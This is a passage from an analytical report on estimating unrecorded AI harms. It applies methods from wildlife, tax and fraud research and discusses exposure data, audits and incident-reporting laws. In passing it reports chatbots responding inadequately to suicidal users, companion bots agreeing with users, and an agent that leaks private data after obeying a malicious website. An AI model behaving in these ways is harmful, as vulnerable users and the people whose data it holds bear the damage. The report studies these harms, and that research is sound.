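| Regulators have set both penalties at €500 per unit, and it moves five staff-months from X to Y | −150 | −€75,000 |
| It improves its paperwork and escapes penalties for 50 units of X | 0 | −€50,000 |

Expected penalties fall in every row, while the change in harm ranges from an increase of 150 units to a decrease of 150.

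Harm rises only if the company's safety budget is more or less fixed, work on X does little to reduce Y, and the difference in penalties is large enough to outweigh the difference in what the work achieves. The budget is most likely to be fixed in the short run, when the company cannot find more people with the right skills. In the longer run, it will hire extra staff to work on X as long as they cost less than the €10,000 a month they save.

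Harm falls if any of these conditions clearly fails. For example, better record-keeping may help engineers find many kinds of fault. If penalties track harm reasonably well, firms will also assign staff where they can reduce harm the most. Firms have more reason to improve their paperwork instead of the product when regulators and courts look mainly at documents, or when the product is hard to fix.

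When companies make chatbots safer for children in response to outside pressure, harms that drew less pressure could stay the same or get worse. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, My AI, under such pressure. Families have sued other chatbot companies mostly over suicide and self-harm, not emotional dependency. A company that wants to avoid such lawsuits might build a filter that recognises suicidal messages and directs the child to a crisis line. That could save lives, but it would do little for a child who spends six hours a day talking to the chatbot and never mentions suicide. Dependency could even increase if the engineers who built the filter were moved from work on limiting excessive use.

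The company might instead stop children from having open-ended conversations with the chatbot. This would reduce self-harm and dependency linked to that chatbot, except among children who lied about their age or moved to a less careful competitor. Lawsuits against the company would probably fall after either change. To find out whether dependency had fallen too, somebody would have to ask the children or measure how they use chatbots, including those of other companies.

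## Estimating the harm that enforcement records miss

Dividing the number of recorded cases by the share of AI harms that lead to a sanction would give the total number of harms, but nobody has measured that share. Researchers who study wildlife, tax evasion and corporate fraud have faced the same problem and have developed ways to estimate a total from incomplete records. All these methods depend on assumptions that the records cannot confirm, and for AI the assumptions are often doubtful.

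### Capture-recapture

Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation works for two lists of cases. Suppose a regulator lists 40 AI harms, researchers list 50, and 10 appear on both lists. The researchers have found 10 of the regulator's 40, or a quarter. If they have also found a quarter of all harms, their 50 cases imply a total of 200. The formula is

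estimated total = cases on list 1 × cases on list 2 ÷ cases on both lists

The two lists contain 80 different harms between them, so 120 would be on neither.

The estimate is rough because it relies on only ten matches. Chapman's version, which is meant for small numbers, adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. It gives 189, with a 95% confidence interval of about 110 to 270.

The formula works only if being on one list does not change a harm's chance of being on the other. If both lists draw on the same news reports, a harm that made the news will probably be on both. Suppose 25 harms are on both lists for this reason, instead of 10. The estimate falls to 40 × 50 ÷ 25 = 80, even though the true number of harms is the same. The two lists already contain 65 different harms, so only 15 seem to be missing.

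AI incident databases probably have this problem. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both rely mainly on news and trade media. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the OECD's monitor indexes similar public reports. A large overlap between these databases might therefore reflect only their use of the same news sources.

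Court records and an incident database would make a better pair, though lawsuits and news coverage prompt each other. Yu, Hutson and colleagues compared two such sources by category rather than case by case, so their study does not show how many harms appear in both.

Lists can also overlap too little. If a regulator doesn't pursue cases that private claimants have already taken to court, its list will share few cases with a list of private lawsuits. An overlap of two cases would raise the estimate to 1,000.

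Even if different people compile the two lists from different sources, the estimate will be too low if some harms are much easier to notice than others. Suppose there are 100 scandals, each with a 50% chance of being on each list, and 900 quiet harms, each with a 2% chance. Both lists will have about 68 cases, with about 25 in common, and the formula will give a total of about 180 harms instead of 1,000.

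Estimating the numbers of scandals and quiet harms separately solves this problem only for the scandals. The lists will usually have no quiet harms in common, so the formula would require dividing by zero.

The total number of cases is also a poor measure of the number of victims. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates both how many incidents went unreported and how many migrants died in them. A study of AI harms would similarly need to estimate victims as well as cases, since one case can involve a single person or a million.

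Matching the cases is another source of error. When Allmendinger and colleagues combined three incident databases, they instructed their language model to keep two records apart when it was unclear whether they described the same incident. This suited their purpose, because a wrong merger would erase an incident. But in capture-recapture, each missed match raises the estimate. If matching finds only eight of the ten shared cases, the estimated total rises from 200 to 250. The AI Incident Database also sometimes groups closely related events under one title, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out, so one entry there may correspond to several elsewhere.

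With three or more lists, statisticians can allow for some dependence between pairs of lists. According to *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), they still need an assumption that the data cannot test. Theodoro tested the method on AI agents' logs, where the true number of actions was known. When three logs lost records at random, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. In another test, one log could not record some actions at all, and the other logs lost 20% more of those actions. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time but was hardly any wider, so someone without the true number would have had no warning that the estimate was wrong.

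### Detection-controlled estimation

Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, developed a method that can work with a single set of inspection results. It starts from the fact that a violation enters the record only if somebody commits it and somebody else detects it:

chance of a recorded violation = chance of a violation × chance of detecting it

Enforcement records would show violations at 6% of companies whether 60% of companies broke the law and the regulator caught 10% of them, or 10% broke the law and the regulator caught 60% of them.

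To separate the rate of violations from the rate of detection, a researcher needs something that affects one but not the other. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) used differences between US tax examiners. If two examiners receive similar tax returns, and one finds evasion in 30% of them and the other in 15%, the second probably catches half as much as the first. The taxpayers did not know who would examine their returns, so the choice of examiner could not have affected how much they evaded.

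This comparison gives only relative detection rates. If the first examiner misses nothing, 30% of taxpayers evade, but if she misses half the evaders, 60% do. Estimating the true rate requires a known reference point, such as an examiner known to catch nearly everything. Without one, the estimate depends on the mathematical form the researcher chooses for the model. Feinstein therefore warns that the absolute rates are less certain than the comparisons.

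The tax estimates still look reasonable. They suggest that examiners detected about half of all evasion, and they put the total for individuals who filed returns in 1982 at $47 billion. The tax authority had estimated $46.2 billion using a different method, based mainly on having examiners recheck some returns with information that the first examiners did not have.

The New York State Comptroller's review of hiring-tool audits allows a similar comparison for AI, because state and city staff examined the same companies. The city's staff appear to have detected far less than the Comptroller's, but the comparison doesn't show how much both missed.

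A regulator could compare its investigators more reliably by assigning them at random to similar companies. If it sends its best investigators to the companies it suspects most, they will find more violations partly because there are more to find. New laws don't help much with estimating missed violations either. The European Commission's new powers over AI models should improve detection, but they also give companies a reason to behave better, so a change in recorded violations could come from either effect.

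### Corporate fraud after Arthur Andersen

The best-known use of this approach solves the problem of the anchor by using the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen. Andersen collapsed soon after an accounting scandal broke in late 2001 at one of its clients, the energy company Enron. It had audited about a fifth of large US public companies. Its other clients had to find new auditors, and these auditors, like journalists and investors, had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed.

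Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 of these former clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Because the companies had acted before they could have expected the extra scrutiny, it could affect detection but not the misconduct itself.

If the two groups were equally dishonest, and the scrutiny exposed all the misconduct at Andersen's former clients, then

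normal detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of Andersen's former clients caught

The table shows results for four measures. The number of cases in each group follows from the totals and ratios that Dyck and colleagues report.

| Measure | Andersen's former clients | Other companies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that an auditor helped expose | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
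| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Class actions over securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| Accounting enforcement by the SEC | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues trust the first two measures most, because new auditors were most likely to expose that kind of misconduct. Together these give a detection rate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later led to a class action. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives their main estimate, that about 10% of large companies commit securities fraud each year, whether or not it is detected.

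That last step applies a detection rate for accounting problems to a wider group of frauds. Using the 47% rate for class actions instead would give an estimate of about 7%. But Dyck and colleagues think 47% is too high, because the extra scrutiny was less likely to expose frauds that did not involve accounting.

Dyck and colleagues used eight measures of fraud from before the collapse to check whether Andersen's other clients were unusually dishonest, as Enron was, and found no significant sign of it. Andersen's clients had somewhat more corrected accounts, 16.4% against 13.7%, but that could be chance. If the difference was real, the detection rate for corrected accounts would be about 40% instead of 34%. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant difference between the groups.

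The assumption that scrutiny exposed all the misconduct at Andersen's former clients is surely false, and it makes the estimate of undetected fraud too low. If scrutiny exposed only 80% of the misconduct, the normal detection rate would be about 26%, not 33%. Dyck and colleagues therefore call their estimate a lower bound.

False accusations could bias the estimate in the opposite direction. All the frauds are alleged, because the cases settled before a verdict. Nervous new auditors may also have corrected accounts that others would have left alone. Some of the extra cases at Andersen's former clients would then reflect suspicion instead of hidden misconduct, and the normal detection rate would be higher than it looks.

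The result also depends on choices that the confidence interval does not cover. An earlier draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014) estimated that only a quarter of frauds come to light and that one in seven large companies was committing fraud. The conclusion that most fraud goes undetected did not change in the revisions, but the exact share is uncertain.

A similar study of AI would need an event that exposed some companies to intense scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. For example, if a firm that audits hiring tools collapsed, its clients might have to get their tools tested again. More often, AI companies are scrutinised after their own incidents. If those companies were twice as likely as others to break the law, a true detection rate of 60% would appear to be 30%.

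Scrutiny is also less likely to expose everything at an AI company. A new auditor can go through old accounts, but an AI company may have replaced the model and deleted the logs.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled cases

A regulator may want to know which companies are probably causing harm, as well as how many. It could train software on the companies it has sanctioned, but ordinary training would treat every other company as harmless. *Learning from positive and unlabelled data* treats the others as unknown. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, compare the problem to medical records, where a patient without a diagnosis is not necessarily healthy.

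The method needs the characteristics of each company and a list of those with sanctions. It also needs the *labelling rate*, the share of harmful companies that receive a sanction. The simplest correction is

chance that a company is harmful = chance that it has a sanction ÷ labelling rate

If 20 of 1,000 companies have a sanction and 10% of harmful companies are sanctioned, about 200 are harmful. At the same rate, if 5% of companies of a certain type have a sanction, any company of that type has a 50% chance of being harmful.

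The labelling rate, meaning the share of harmful companies that have been sanctioned, is hard to find. Bekker and Davis show that the rate and the number of harmful companies can each be calculated from the other, but a list of sanctions contains neither. Some methods estimate the rate from the same data by making further assumptions. An audit of randomly chosen companies would give a more reliable estimate.

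Even with the correct rate, the formula works only if every harmful company is equally likely to receive a sanction. The invented example below has 200 famous companies and 800 obscure ones. A fifth of each group is harmful, but authorities are six times as likely to sanction a harmful company if it is famous.

| | Famous | Obscure |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 200 | 800 |
| Harmful companies | 40 | 160 |
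| Share of harmful companies with a sanction | 30% | 5% |
| Companies with a sanction | 12 | 8 |
| Estimate using the overall labelling rate of 10% | 120 | 80 |
| Estimate using each group's own rate | 40 | 160 |

The overall rate gives the right total of 200, but it suggests that 60% of famous companies and only 10% of obscure ones are harmful. A regulator that relied on these percentages would inspect famous companies even more, and the next round of sanctions would widen the gap.

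Real records of AI harm have biases like this. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases over-represent large English-speaking companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI agents, cautions that companies with mature disclosure programmes become more visible in its records. A company that is more open about its failures could therefore look worse than its competitors.

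Using each group's own labelling rate fixes the problem in the table. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) proposes a method of this kind and finds that it outperforms the simple correction when the labels are biased. But to use it, a regulator would have to know or estimate how likely it is to catch each type of offender.

A statistical test might at least show the regulator that labelling is uneven. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) evaluates such a test on data in which the researchers had hidden some of the correct labels. They could check whether the test worked because they knew those labels, which nobody knows for AI companies.

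If the only bias is that less obvious offenders are less likely to receive a sanction, the software can still rank companies correctly, though its estimated chances will be too low. A company's fame is a more damaging bias because it can affect the chance of a sanction without affecting the harm.

The standard method also assumes that every positive label is correct. If a regulator mostly sanctions companies for missing paperwork, the software will learn to find companies with missing paperwork.

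### Bounds

The methods so far give a single best estimate, which may be wrong if an assumption fails. The economist Charles Manski developed the alternative of reporting the whole range of answers the data allow and adding assumptions only if they are credible.

Suppose a regulator has inspected 100 of 1,000 companies and found that 20 discriminate. If none of the other 900 discriminate, the total is 20, and if they all do, it is 920. The true share is therefore between 2% and 92%. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that the width of such a range grows in proportion to the share of missing data. Here the data is missing for 90% of companies, so the range is 90 percentage points wide.

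That range is too wide to be useful, but a modest assumption narrows it. If the companies the regulator chose were at least as likely to discriminate as the rest, then at most 20% of the other 900 discriminate. That makes at most 200 companies in total, so the range shrinks to between 2% and 20%. Anyone who doubts the regulator's judgement can keep the wider range.

In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose using Manski's bounds to study whether AI systems cause more harm when they act with less human oversight. They would apply the bounds to AI incident databases, which they note favour highly visible incidents. The more incidents go unreported, the wider the range of possible answers. Srivastava and Sah do not calculate any bounds, but an invented example shows how this could work.

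Suppose 1,000 highly automated systems have 60 reported harms and 1,000 less automated ones have 20. The reported rate is three times as high for the first group.

| Largest share of harms that could be unreported in either group | Harms from highly automated systems | Harms from less automated systems | Possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| 50% | 60–120 | 20–40 | 1.5–6 |
| 80% | 60–300 | 20–100 | 0.6–15 |

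The finding that the highly automated systems are more harmful holds as long as less than two thirds of the harms in each group could be unreported. It therefore holds if at most half could be unreported, but if up to 80% could be, the data do not show which group is worse.

Limits on a record's error rates can also be used to bound the true number of harms. Suppose a database has 100 cases, of which 60–90% involve real harm, and it includes 5–20% of all real harms. The true number is then between 300 (60 ÷ 0.20) and 1,800 (90 ÷ 0.05). *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) uses similar reasoning to bound how common something is, given limits on the error rates of language models' judgements.

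For AI, the upper bound is usually the weakest part of the estimate. Calculating it requires either a limit on the share of harms that are missing or the number of companies, systems or people that could be affected, and often nobody has a reliable figure for any of these. A wide range can still be enough for a decision. For example, a legislator who would act if at least 1% of employers used discriminatory software can decide to act on an estimate of 2% to 20%.

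### Harms outside every definition

All four methods can help find unrecorded cases of harms the law already recognises, but they cannot show how common a harm is if it falls outside the definition each list uses.

The choice of definition can change an estimate by more than its statistical uncertainty. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of large companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a confidence interval of 7% to 14%. When they count misreported accounts instead, excluding simple clerical errors, the figure is 41%.

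The problem is worse for a harm that no law covers. In the first example, a regulator listed 40 harms, researchers listed 50, and 10 were on both lists. Suppose 20 of the researchers' cases involve children who became emotionally dependent on a chatbot, and no law lets the regulator act on that, so those cases could never have appeared on its list. The estimate for harms that could have appeared on both lists is then 40 × 30 ÷ 10 = 120, not 200.

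The other 80 are not an estimate of emotional dependency, because the regulator's list contains no information about it. The researchers found 20 cases, but the true number could be 20 or any larger number. If the researchers had also left dependency out of their definition, the estimate would be 120, and nothing in either list would suggest that a type of harm was missing.

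## Measuring AI harm without enforcement records

Statistical corrections can only adjust existing records, so finding harms that nobody has recorded requires other sources. These sources can check the enforcement record only if they are *independent* of it, meaning that their results would be the same whatever regulators and courts had done. No available source is perfectly independent, and those free of regulators' influence often depend on someone else.

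| Source | What it can measure | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | How common a problem is, including among companies nobody suspects | Whether the auditors can recognise the problem |
| Direct tests of AI systems | How often a system fails on given inputs | The tester's choice of inputs |
| Population surveys | How many people use AI, and the harms they know about | What people notice, remember and admit |
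| Company usage data | How people use a product and how often it fails them | What the company measures and publishes |
| Injury and crash records | Injuries, whether or not anyone complained | Whether somebody linked the injury to AI |
| Mandatory incident reports | Failures that only the company knows about | The legal definition and the company's honesty |

### Exposure

Even a complete count of harms has to be divided by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, to show how dangerous a technology is. Suppose one robotaxi company has 30 crashes in ten million miles and another has 10 crashes in one million miles. The second company has fewer crashes but a higher crash rate, 10 per million miles compared with 3.

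In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) describes self-driving cars as the one area of AI where both the number of harms and the amount of use are largely available, because companies have to report crashes and the cars record their mileage. An estimated 99% of the 500 largest US companies use applicant tracking systems, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes, because neither the employers nor the software companies have to disclose it.

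The choice of denominator can also change the result. Santoro points out that a hospital could count every output of its AI systems, every decision in which a clinician used one, or every patient whose care involved one. In the invented example below, two hospitals each have ten patients harmed by AI errors.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AI outputs | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Patients whose care involved AI | 5,000 | 10,000 |
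| Harm per output | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harm per patient | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |

Hospital A looks ten times safer per output but half as safe per patient. Its harm rate per output may be low only because its software produces many background scores that nobody reads. A patient choosing a hospital would care about the per-patient rate, while an engineer looking for faults in the software might want the per-output rate.

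### Chatbots and self-harm

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates harm and exposure for a problem that seldom becomes public. Any conversation in which a US user seeks support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm counts as exposure. It also counts as harm if the chatbot encourages the suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them.

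Incident databases contain very few of these conversations. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. The OECD's monitor had eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but removing duplicates and general news stories left one case in 2024 and three in 2025.

They therefore built an estimate from usage data, most of it about OpenAI's ChatGPT:

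1. They estimated how many people in the United States used any chatbot in a given week, from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of the market and the share of its users who are American. The number rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week. This figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). With 50 million weekly users, it would mean 75,000 conversations a week, or 3.9 million a year.
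3. They used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbot responded inadequately. They put this at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with an inadequate response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
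| Share with an inadequate response (harm per exposure) | 60% | 33% | Down 44% |

On these estimates, the average chatbot conversation became safer, but total harm rose because many more people were using chatbots. Someone who saw only the incidents would probably conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous. The rate of harm per conversation is the better guide to whether safeguards are improving, while a health service planning for people in crisis needs the total.

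Dividing the two incidents by the 2.4 million conversations does not give the share of harms that the database records, because the incidents are deaths, while many people who receive an inadequate response may come to no further harm, and one person can have several such conversations. The share of deaths recorded depends on how often an inadequate response contributes to a death, which nobody knows. If one in 100,000 did, there would have been 24 deaths in 2024, and the database would have recorded about 8% of them. If the rate were one in a million, there would have been two or three deaths, and the database would have recorded most of them.

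The totals are probably also much too high, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to make the model fail. It warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The trend may still be correct. If the real failure rate was always a tenth of the test rate, there were 240,000 inadequate responses in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, and harm per exposure fell by the same 44%.

A more serious weakness is that the entire fall comes from the last five months of 2025, when OpenAI updated its models, and relies on the company's automated grading of its own updates. Clinicians who compared responses for OpenAI judged that the October model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, an earlier model, in hard conversations about suicide and self-harm. That is a smaller improvement than the drop from 60% to 8%, which is an 87% reduction. Using the clinicians' figure from October onwards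 would raise the 2025 total to roughly 5 million and the year's failure rate to about 40%, still lower than in 2024.

The estimate also extends OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, though OpenAI's share of users had fallen to around 60% by the end of 2025. Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. Companion chatbots have fewer users, but they are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with users, so they may fail more often. If they did not improve in 2025, the average failure rate for all chatbots fell by less than estimated.

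Even for ChatGPT, the 0.15% is uncertain. OpenAI published it in October 2025, and the estimate applies it to two full years. OpenAI explains that detecting something so rare means tolerating some false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, two thirds of the 0.15% would be mistakes. The software can also miss people. *Helping people when they need it most* says that OpenAI's classifier sometimes underestimates how severe a message is. OpenAI has also noted that signs of risk can be spread across many ordinary-looking messages.

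The researchers tried to allow for such errors by assuming that each harm figure could be off by a factor of two and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. In their simulations, exposure rose while harm per exposure fell 58.6% of the time, and both rose 9.8% of the time. In the other 31.6%, at least one trend was too flat to classify. The fall is therefore far from certain, although 58.6% is not a measured probability, because the error factors are rough guesses.

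These figures have an advantage over enforcement records because they don't depend on whether a regulator has sanctioned anyone. However, OpenAI decides what to measure and what to publish, and outsiders cannot check the conversations. The company also has a reason to present its product as safe, because families have sued it over suicides.

### Surveys, direct tests and injury records

Surveys can measure exposure without a company's help. The framework cites one from December 2025 in which 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information, twice as many as the year before. In another, from spring 2025, 52% of US teenagers regularly used AI companions. Surveys can also measure harms that people know about, including ones too private for a news story. But they miss harms that people never discover, such as discrimination against a rejected job applicant, and they can't reach chatbot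 users who have died.

Direct tests do not require anyone to notice a harm. A researcher can send a hiring tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, or pose as a suicidal teenager and record how a chatbot responds. Three of the 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database were reports of such tests. The tests show what a system can do, but nobody is injured in them, and the total harm depends on how often real users have similar conversations.

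Death certificates and hospital records depend less on enforcement than most other sources do, because a doctor records an injury whether or not anybody blames a company for it. But the doctor may not know that the patient used a chatbot. If suicides rose in a year when chatbot use tripled, the records alone could not separate the effect of chatbots from the effect of unemployment or anything else that changed. Crash records have much less of this problem because it is usually obvious which car was involved.

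### Random audits of US tax returns

Tax authorities have long used random audits to find out what their ordinary audits miss. The IRS, the US tax authority, mostly audits returns that its criteria flag as likely to contain errors, but it also examines a random sample almost line by line. For the 2014 tax year, about 2% of the returns it audited came from the random sample.

Ordinary audits are a poor guide to how honest taxpayers are. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that audit revenue fell from roughly $10 billion to $6.5 billion in one year. The IRS had lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff and begun about 30% fewer audits of individuals. Random audits estimate the share of returns with errors instead of the total that auditors find. A smaller sample makes that estimate less precise but does not bias it downward.

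In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues used nearly 72,000 random audits to examine how the IRS chooses its ordinary ones. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

Elzayn and colleagues studied people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low incomes. They found that Black claimants were more likely to be audited than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts. Someone who saw only the ordinary audits might instead assume that Black taxpayers underpaid more.

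Elzayn and colleagues also used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit, which was possible because the audits included people the IRS would not normally have audited. When they selected the claimants who seemed most likely to have overclaimed credits, as the IRS says its main program for these claimants does, they selected Black claimants more often than others, but less often when they selected for total unpaid tax. The people who owed most were typically hiding business income, and they were disproportionately not Black.

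The disparity therefore came largely from the agency's choice of which kind of violation to look for. Looking for total unpaid tax would uncover more of it, though each audit would cost more. A regulator could similarly use random inspections of AI companies to find out whether it was spending its time on minor violations because it had chosen to target them.

Random selection does not help if the auditors cannot recognise the problem. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) studied 105,167 random audits for tax years 2006 to 2013. The auditors found that people at most income levels had not reported about 4% to 5% of their income, but they found less than 1% unreported among the richest 0.01%.

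Random audits probably made the richest taxpayers look more honest than they were, because the audits missed evasion that targeted enforcement revealed. Guyton and colleagues found that random audits had rarely detected the offshore accounts that people admitted to hiding when questioned in a separate crackdown. Auditors also seldom examined the private businesses that rich people owned. After correcting for both gaps, the researchers estimated that the top 1% accounted for 20% to 44% of all unreported income, compared with 11% in the random audits.

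In New York City, the State Comptroller's review did not cover employers that had published no bias audit. Random inspections could have covered them, but would not have helped inspectors notice the faults they overlooked in published audits. Random inspections are also an inefficient way to measure rare harms. If 300 inspections find no offenders, as many as 1% of companies could still be offending.

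### Who pays the auditor

An auditor may also recognise a problem and not report it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories must choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would cost. Some auditors had apparently not taken the measurements.

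Over two years, the researchers changed the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate high enough to cover the work.
- They had independent engineers repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings were more accurate.

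Engineers also repeated measurements at some factories still under the old system and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put pollution below the legal limit. Such false readings were 80% less common under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors.

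The factories with the new system then reduced their pollution. The biggest reductions were at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties if an auditor told the truth. The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together.

To keep auditors honest, Gujarat's old system already barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator bar auditors who filed false reports. New York City's law on hiring tools likewise requires an independent auditor but lets the employer choose and pay one. Assigning auditors at random would stop employers from choosing lenient ones. Repeating the measurements would be harder than in Gujarat, because the second auditor would need the same version of the model and data on the same applicants.

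### What companies have to report

A company may know about failures that surveys and outside tests would miss, so several laws require AI companies to report them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* summarises these duties as of May 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide or deploy them | Serious incidents | National authorities |
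| EU AI Act, general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Companies that provide them | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model | State authorities |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model | State authorities |

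The framework's researchers found no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI, and none of these laws requires incident reports to be public. The reports may help regulators, but an outside researcher checking the regulators' work could not rely on seeing them.

The American laws also leave out most everyday harm. A teenager's suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot does not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, so the developer would not normally have to report it. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, but the company would first have to learn of the death and connect it to the chatbot.

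Even when an incident is reported, the report may not explain much. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that voluntary databases usually lack sensitive details such as an AI agent's reasoning or browsing history. It recommends that companies keep activity logs and give investigators access to them. Without logs, an investigator might be unable to tell whether an agent sent private data to a stranger because of a fault in the model or because it followed instructions from a malicious website.

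### Reports that can lead to sanctions

Companies have little reason to report an incident if the report could be used against them. Suppose an incident would lead to a €1 million fine, and regulators have a 5% chance of discovering it on their own. Staying silent has an expected cost of €50,000, while reporting costs €1 million. An additional fine for concealment would have to exceed €19 million to make reporting cheaper, since 5% of €20 million is €1 million. A legislator could instead exempt companies that report promptly from the fine, so that reporting would cost them nothing.

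In aviation, pilots and others can report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. According to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, people who report get immunity from civil liability and from FAA penalties such as losing a flying certificate. The public can see only anonymised reports.

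In the United States, drug manufacturers must report harmful reactions to the Food and Drug Administration. Doctors and patients may report them voluntarily, and the law shields healthcare providers from civil liability for doing so. The database of reports is public, so outside researchers can search it for dangers the agency has missed.

Gailmard and colleagues recommend a similar mixture for AI, with mandatory reports of a narrow set of severe incidents and voluntary reports of the rest. They suggest protecting companies that report promptly and were not wilfully negligent. However, a company that expects immunity has less incentive to prevent incidents. Legislators could preserve some of that incentive by protecting the company from fines but keeping it liable to its victims, though the fear of lawsuits would still discourage some reports.

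Gailmard and colleagues note that voluntary reporting systems suffer from under-reporting even when they offer legal protections. They also warn that reports, like any other count of harms, cannot show how large a risk is without a measure of exposure.

### The need for a definition of harm

A critic could object that all these methods have the same problem as enforcement records, because somebody still has to decide what counts as harm. Using a researcher's judgement instead of a regulator's only moves the problem. If the researcher's definition also needs checking, that check will need its own definition, and so on without end.

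The sources rely on such judgements. Guyton and colleagues acknowledge that where the line between legal tax avoidance and evasion is unclear, their definition "requires taking a stance", and they defer to the auditors. OpenAI's clinicians agreed on only 71–77% of their ratings of chatbot responses, while two people who called half the responses bad at random would agree 50% of the time. The OECD's definition of an AI incident, which Ezell and colleagues quote, includes breaches of laws that protect labour and intellectual property rights.

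A measure of harm can depend on a definition without being circular. Suppose researchers count a chatbot's response as harmful if it encourages a user to hurt themselves. If they found a million such responses in a country where no regulator had ever sanctioned a chatbot company, that would be evidence that regulators had missed harm. They could never find such evidence if they defined harm as whatever regulators had sanctioned.

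Researchers can also stop the regress in practice by checking whether their conclusion depends on how they define harm. For example, they could count the chatbot responses that every clinician considers harmful, and then those that at least one clinician does. If both counts fall by half after an update, people who disagree about individual responses can still agree that the chatbot improved. If one count falls and the other rises, the conclusion depends on a value judgement, and the researchers should publish both counts.

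The objection is stronger when the definition of harm comes from the law. Random tax audits can reveal which violations ordinary audits miss, but not whether the tax code forbids the right things. Reports of legal infringements under the EU's AI Act have the same limit. Measurement also can't settle disputes about values. It can establish how many people lost their jobs to automation, but not whether losing a job that way is a harm that society should prevent.

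### When sources agree

Since every source has faults, researchers often look for a conclusion that several sources support. How much this helps depends on whether the sources could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each of two sources has a 30% chance of showing a fall in harm when harm has risen. If their errors are unrelated, there is a 9% chance that both will be wrong. If both rely on the same news stories, the chance could be as high as 30%, in which case the second source would add nothing.

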